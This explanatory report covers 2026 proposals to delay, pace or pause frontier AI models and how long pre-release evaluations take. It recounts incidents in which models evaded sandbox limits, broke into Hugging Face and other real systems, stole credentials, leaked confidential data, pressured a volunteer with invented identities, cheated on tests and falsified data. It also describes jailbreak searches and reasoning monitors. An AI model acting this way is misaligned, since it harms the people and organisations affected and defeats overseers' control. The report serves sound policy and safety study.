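# Requests for more time to assess frontier AI models, and what a pause or slowdown would require

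## Why do people ask for more time before a new AI model is used?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Developers, the companies that train these models, include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People use frontier models to write software, do research and answer questions, and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. During 2026, campaigners, AI company staff, company heads and legislators asked for more time to examine the most capable models before anyone uses them. Some want a government preview of a few weeks, while others want a worldwide halt in development.

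People ask for more time because they worry about misuse and misalignment. Misuse is a risk because a model that can find security holes in software, for example, is as useful to a criminal as to the software's owner. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it or gave it its task. A delay that helps with misuse may do little about misalignment, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a misaligned model can do damage while it is still inside the company.

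### From training to general release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model and its tests, gives dates for most of the stages.

Training came first and had two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text from websites, other datasets and the output of other AI models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a grader rewards the successful attempts. A model in post-training already runs code and operates software, so it can already misbehave. Anthropic's researchers found attempts to get around the limits on network access in about 0.05% of training episodes, and successful attempts in about 0.01%.

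The next step was internal deployment, the developer's use of the model in its own work. Anthropic had let its staff use earlier models as soon as a version looked ready. The early results for Mythos Preview worried the company enough that it added a 24-hour check. During that time, only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The team found no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals", and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

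Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic gave a preview of the model to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic kept it from everyone else, largely because of the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but on 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, for general use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, called Fable 5 the first widespread release from this more powerful tier. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. Anthropic said at the launch that requests the classifiers link to hacking, biology or chemistry go to an older, weaker model. Only selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards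 lifted.

So the public got access to this class of model fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff and nine weeks after the partners. The partner stage can be much shorter. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability.

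### Four kinds of delay

The requests for time attach to different points on this path. They differ most in what they allow to continue.

| Delay | Where it falls | What has to wait | What can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review window | A fixed period before release, in which a government or outside body has access to the model | Release | Internal deployment, and work on the next model |
| Hold | Before use or release, until the developer fixes a stated problem | One particular model | Work on every other model |
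| Research wait | After training, for a set period | Use of the new model to help build its successors | Other uses of the model, and research by people and older models |
| Pause | Before or during training, for a set time or until a condition comes true | Training or development above a stated level | Use and sale of existing models |

Anthropic placed a partial hold on Mythos Preview. Its staff and partners kept using the model, but the company made wider access to such capabilities conditional on stronger safeguards. The hold was voluntary, and Anthropic says its safety framework (its published policy on testing and risk) did not require it. A review window ends on a set date whatever the testers have found, so it only provides information unless somebody can then impose a hold.

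The research wait is the least familiar of the four. It is a response to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "speed limits" on this process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A research wait need not delay public release, so customers could in principle be using a model before the developer's own researchers are allowed to use it in their work on its successor.

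Delaying only a model's release outside the company does nothing about the risks of using it inside. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner preview began, and the most worrying behaviour the company saw came from that use. The 24-hour check had missed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called this an important detail that others had overlooked. Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. More rarely, the model put confidential company information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to a member of staff.

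It seems that a longer check before internal deployment would have caught some of these problems. Anthropic says the short window drew attention to the most blatant failures, and that rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts. More days would help with both. But they would not remove a conflict that Anthropic also describes. The check limited the model to a few people, while the variety of situations that exposed its faults came with wide use.

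### Why the time is short

A developer that waits alone may lose its lead. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the world's strongest model in cybersecurity. Twelve weeks later OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported. Both companies were describing their own products, but their claims suggest how short a lead can be. If a lead lasts about three months, a three-month delay that binds only the leader would erase it.

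Waiting also costs money. By the time a model is ready for testing, the developer has already paid to train it but can't yet sell it to most potential customers. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and so accepted safeguards broad enough to catch harmless requests as well. More precise safeguards would have meant a later release. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can push companies towards lower standards, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The nine weeks between the Mythos preview and the launch of Fable 5 partly fit that account, but partners were paying for Mythos Preview in the meantime, at more than twice the later price of Fable 5.

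Another reason is automated AI research, the use of AI models to do the research that produces better ones. An earlier Claude model summarised and rated several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview so that researchers could look for signs of trouble. OpenAI said that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, which had not been true of its earlier models. In April Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. If automation does speed up research, more and more progress will happen during a review of fixed length. The developer could have a stronger model running internally before the testers have reported on the one they were given.

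### The events of 2026

The hacking ability of Mythos Preview turned a long-standing argument for more time into a practical problem. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software within about a month. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the flaws it had validated, and 99% of them were still unfixed. The extra time was mainly for the software's maintainers, who needed to fix the flaws before attackers could get a similar model.

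On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and searched for the answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month later, describes how they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected.

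In Hugging Face's own account, the agents seem more persistent than destructive. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their 17,600 actions failed, and an employee who worked on the company's post-mortem noted that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI attributes the main break-in to a research model that it never meant to release. A review window that counts back from a release date would not have covered this model, and neither would a hold that applies only to release. Only a rule about training, testing or internal use could have covered it.

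OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. In the worst case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a configuration error had left the internet open, although their instructions said they had no access to it. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That reading is convenient for the developer, and it fits poorly with the four runs against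 the first organisation. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model never stopped for that reason.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing models. In July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin was sometimes narrow. This complicates the case for more testing time because the testing itself created the danger. Longer tests by more outside bodies would need better containment than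 AISI had in July.

More cases surfaced in September. OpenAI reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Transluce, a research lab, found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site. Huamani and Burke (2026) of the Associated Press wrote in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company had found no sign of access to non-public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved.

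The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, studied the Hugging Face break-in and stressed that no human had directed the individual steps. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it concluded that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. If the panel is right that safeguards are falling behind, slowing the development of capabilities would give the people who build safeguards a chance to catch up.

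Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel has turned a failure of company oversight into a technical mystery, and they prefer to rely on corporate liability. OpenAI's own record gives their argument a good deal of support. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was already running a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

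Closer supervision inside the company looks like a more direct remedy for this incident than a longer wait before release. But supervision also takes time to build. OpenAI paused part of its training after the break-in while its engineers strengthened the controls.

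## What is being asked for, of whom, and for how long?

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Their request is the mildest of the main ones, because granting it would not delay any model. Other people want outside tests before release, a slower pace of development, or a complete stop above some level.

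### The means to slow down

The signatories say AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the models. They argue that society may need more time, but that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down.

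A copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most of their colleagues did not. In one count that Mowshowitz reprints, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

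The signatories disagree about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposes any stop. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary. All of them could accept the claim that society "may need the option" of more time.

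Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt development, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. He is probably right, but because the wording is soft, legislators can't learn from the letter when a slowdown should begin or how long it should last.

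OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

### Tests before release

In June, Amodei had already asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model if it presented an unacceptable risk. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass a regulator's tests. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner.

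Amodei gave no number of days. A model would wait until the tests and any repairs were finished, so his proposal is closer to a hold than to a review window. He also wanted to limit the government's power to the four listed risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised to put substantial money behind it. Until then the company had mostly supported laws that require disclosure, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says this was because detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own safety policy, where nearly all of the compliance work can go into a fixed list of requirements that turns out to omit the real dangers.

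OpenAI made a similar request just before the autumn debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment. OpenAI would apply the rules according to what a model can do, while Amodei would decide which models to test by the computing power used in training. Computing power is a cruder measure than capability, which is what people worry about, but developers know it before training starts, whereas capability has to be tested.

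Amodei's June plan limited the government's power to deployment. The gap became obvious a month later, because that power would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### A slower pace

By September Amodei wanted more than tests, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

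His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, independent testers with access like an employee's, a permanent place inside the company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
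3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting". He thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He did not say how much development should slow.

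According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed the essay's call. The essay gave no figure for the pace, so their support didn't commit them to one.

Altman had been moving in this direction since July, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). His reason then was that society needed time to harden itself against new capabilities. In September he promised that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and he too added that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). The gap between endorsement and practice is easier to see with Musk and Hassabis. Musk's company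 was notably absent from the July letter. In late November, Hassabis's Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to limit, for the latest leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

#### The research wait

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei gave a figure for part of his plan. The essay outlines a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

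Under the speed limit, each frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would face a research wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

The November plan also closes the gap in the June one. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials could not make secret or arbitrary decisions. For the fifth principle, Amodei favours stopping models that reach certain levels of capability if safety and security have not improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is safe enough to continue.

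*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei wants the federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day research wait as an experiment.

#### Shared ceilings

OpenAI's proposal could stop more than Amodei's research wait, but only if its rivals agree. On 22 November, Pachocki called on developers to adopt common ceilings and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He warned that AI could begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. Altman called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg.

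Pachocki would set the ceilings partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models score lower, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is useful because developers can track it during training. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text, and post-training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Pachocki did not name a starting level or a date.

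Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later turned this into a series of thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarises the post, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say how a developer would pass it.

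### A halt

The idea of stopping altogether is older than these proposals. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the supporters, but no heads of AI companies apart from Elon Musk.

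No leading developer announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched xAI that July. Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The signatories had proposed using the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Developers could have used those protocols in 2026, even if the models of 2023 were poor test subjects.

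In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", rather than for a stated period like the 2023 pause. Developers could still build weaker systems, provided somebody could tell in advance which training runs might produce a superintelligence.

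ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators, wants governments to adopt such a prohibition in national law and by international agreement. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years.

Lifland wants a broader and earlier pause. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

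Amodei rejects any pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Lifland's plan partly addresses the concern about authoritarian states, because the pause would end if China refused to join. They disagree more deeply about how long alignment will take. If one or two years of extra work would make the risk very small, as Amodei suggests, the United States might be able to do that work before China catches up. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, far longer than the US lead. Amodei mostly asserts his more hopeful view rather than arguing for it, but Lifland's estimate is also a judgement, and nobody has a good way to measure how much alignment work remains.

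In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares frontier AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

| Request | Asked of | Trigger | Length | Who ends the delay | On refusal |
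|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, staff letter, July 2026 | US government | None | None | Nobody needs to | Nothing |
| Amodei's testing law, June 2026 | Congress | A model above a set level of training compute | As long as testing and repairs take | Government, after outside tests | Government blocks or reverses release |
| Amodei's research wait, November 2026 | Congress | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | Perhaps 60–90 days | The law, unless an agency extends the wait | The developer breaks federal law |
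| OpenAI's shared ceilings, November 2026 | All frontier developers | An agreed score for perplexity and other measures | Until monitoring reaches a milestone | Open | Open; depends on developers' promises |
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training beyond GPT-4's level | At least six months | Open | Governments impose a moratorium |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Open | Open |
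| Lifland's pause, December 2026 | The United States, then China | Immediate | Until a deal, or until talks fail | Open | Slow development resumes if China refuses |

A government that wanted to act soon would find Amodei's proposals the easiest to turn into law, because he says who would have the power to block a model. This gives Anthropic an advantage in the debate, whatever the merits of its plan.

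### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House AI czar until March, calls the November plan regulatory capture, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) described the companies as pleading for limits, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) added that perhaps they just wanted to block new competitors.

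Sacks had set out his alternative in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling the companies that if they don't want superintelligence, they can just "agree not to build it". He said they should stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

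The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and strong security cost a lot whatever the size of the company, so they burden a newcomer more than Anthropic or OpenAI. A threshold for computing power protects small developers only until they try to compete at the frontier. Amodei also presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and rivals who all slow down together may well keep their present ranking. The charge fits the research wait less well. The wait would apply to models that are significantly more capable, so it would mostly hold back whoever is ahead and give the others time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that.

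Amodei answers Sacks directly on liability in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that safety needs both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. A court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The European Union's rule is stricter. From 9 December, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove the maker was at fault.

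Sacks's suggestion that the companies simply agree among themselves is harder to follow. The July signatories' point was that nobody wants to slow down alone, and competitors might need antitrust relief to make such an agreement.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) criticizes the proposals and says he would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission act more aggressively than let the industry design its own rules. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic went ahead with its plans to go public. Karpf thinks that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise whatever gets in its way.

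Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites has no such power. Karpf also raises the question of pay. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

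Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The November plan repeats both requests. Even if the law required companies to admit evaluators, Congress would still have to decide who pays them and whether they can work for the company afterwards.

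### Public opinion

Most Americans favour caution, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The question was about rules in general, so it doesn't measure how many people would accept a halt.

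The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults with its 2025 statement. It reported that 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept such AI under the right conditions with people who would never accept it, and it comes from the organisation that campaigns for the ban.

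Support for an actual pause was lower. In April 2023, soon after the first open letter, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 US adults and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some AI development and 25% would oppose it. All three surveys predate the break-ins of 2026.

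## What can testers find out in two weeks, a month or three months?

Amodei's research wait of 60 to 90 days would be justified only if testers could learn something in that time that developers or governments could act on. In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers examine a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards. They can do some of this work in parallel, but the rest depends on the results of earlier steps, so extra staff can't make it start sooner.

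### The steps of an evaluation

Testers first need access to the model. The simplest kind is an account like a customer's. Deeper access may include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) or a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Testers also need a secure place to work. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised its outside testers a set of recommended security controls for the riskier tests. In October, AISI described security work that was still unfinished after its own incident in July.

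Testers next need to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better instructions, better software tools or more computing power. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Refusals can also hide ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, while experts scored 80%. Astra's score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Testers should do elicitation before the full capability tests, because otherwise the scores will be too low.

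Different teams can then test for cyber, biological and autonomy risks at the same time. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four difficulty levels and on simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Harder tests take longer. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. An attack on an operating system took it less than 12 hours. The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on long hacking tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

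Biological tests are mostly questions and prediction problems, which a model can answer quickly but experts need a long time to prepare. For its newest tests, OpenAI had to find unpublished laboratory results so that Astra could not have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also says that studies of people doing real laboratory work with Astra's help might change its conclusions.

To assess autonomy, OpenAI tested whether Astra could find 41 real bugs in the company's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them. METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do without human help, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete.

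Testers also have to check the transcripts, because models can cheat. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. A high score obtained by cheating is weak evidence of hacking ability, and a model that fails a test because it tried to cheat may have been able to solve it honestly.

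If the developer has nearly finished the safeguards, testers can start attacking them as soon as they have access. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safety rules that works for many forbidden requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* in December 2025, the time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding one in GPT-5.5 took six hours in April 2026. Four private companies found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and then fixed them.

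Testers can also study behaviour in parallel, to learn what a model does when it has an opportunity to deceive people or exceed its instructions. This is difficult because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

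Finding out why a model misbehaves takes much longer. AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project and published its investigation on 23 October, about twelve weeks after the incident. The researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, but they still had to rebuild the original exercise as a simulation and run several models through it.

Developers can't fix a fault until somebody finds it, and testers can't start a second round of tests until it's fixed. If the developer only adjusts a classifier, the model itself stays the same and most capability results still hold. But if the developer retrains the model, testers can't assume that any earlier results apply.

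### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The public record for 2025 and 2026 is incomplete but includes a few definite figures.

In April 2026 AISI told OpenAI about the universal jailbreak it had found in GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside attackers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that the public therefore had no way to know whether the safeguards were good enough.

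| Tester and model | Documented time | What the tester left open |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week before release | The released version, since METR received an earlier one |
| METR, GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks before release | Alignment and misuse |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak | Whether the final safeguards worked |
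| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days, two of them with high-volume access | Whether the model is aligned |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Limited", with no number of days | How well monitors can catch the model during long tasks |

Apollo, which had three days to test Astra, said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because the window was so short. METR's assessment also had gaps, but it might have left them even with more time, because it had set out to study three particular threats.

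AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears less often in these records. In July it worked with AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found the model less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. In 2024, under earlier names, the two bodies jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

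### The same work in 14, 30 and 90 days

In the schedule below, a developer hands over a nearly finished model on day 1, each kind of test has its own capable team, there are no serious setbacks, and the testers keep the last three days of the window for writing their report. Most of the durations are assumptions, because developers and testers rarely publish them.

| Step | Length | Basis | Days | Shortest window with room for it |
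|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 days | Assumed | 1–3 | 14 days |
| Short study of behaviour | 3 days | Sourced: Apollo's test of Astra | 4–6 | 14 days |
| Elicitation | 7 days | Assumed | 4–10 | 14 days |
| First attack on the safeguards | 7 days | Assumed; one jailbreak took AISI six hours | 4–10 | 14 days |
| Full cyber, biological and autonomy tests | 10 days | Assumed; OpenAI's longest hacking tests took 12–41 hours each | 11–20 | 30 days |
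| Repair of the safeguards | 7 days | Assumed | 11–17 | 30 days |
| Second attack on the safeguards | 5 days | Assumed | 18–22 | 30 days |
| Retraining and a repeat of the full tests | 31 days | Assumed: 21 for retraining, 10 for tests | 23–53 | 90 days |
| In-depth study of one behaviour | About 12 weeks | Sourced: AISI's study of its July incident | 4–87 | 90 days |

In a 14-day window, testing has to stop on day 11, which leaves one day for full capability tests that need ten. The testers would probably cut elicitation short and run their standard tests early. They would get scores on time, but a dangerous model would look weaker than it is. They could find jailbreaks but not check whether the fixes worked. AISI was in much the same position with GPT-5.5.

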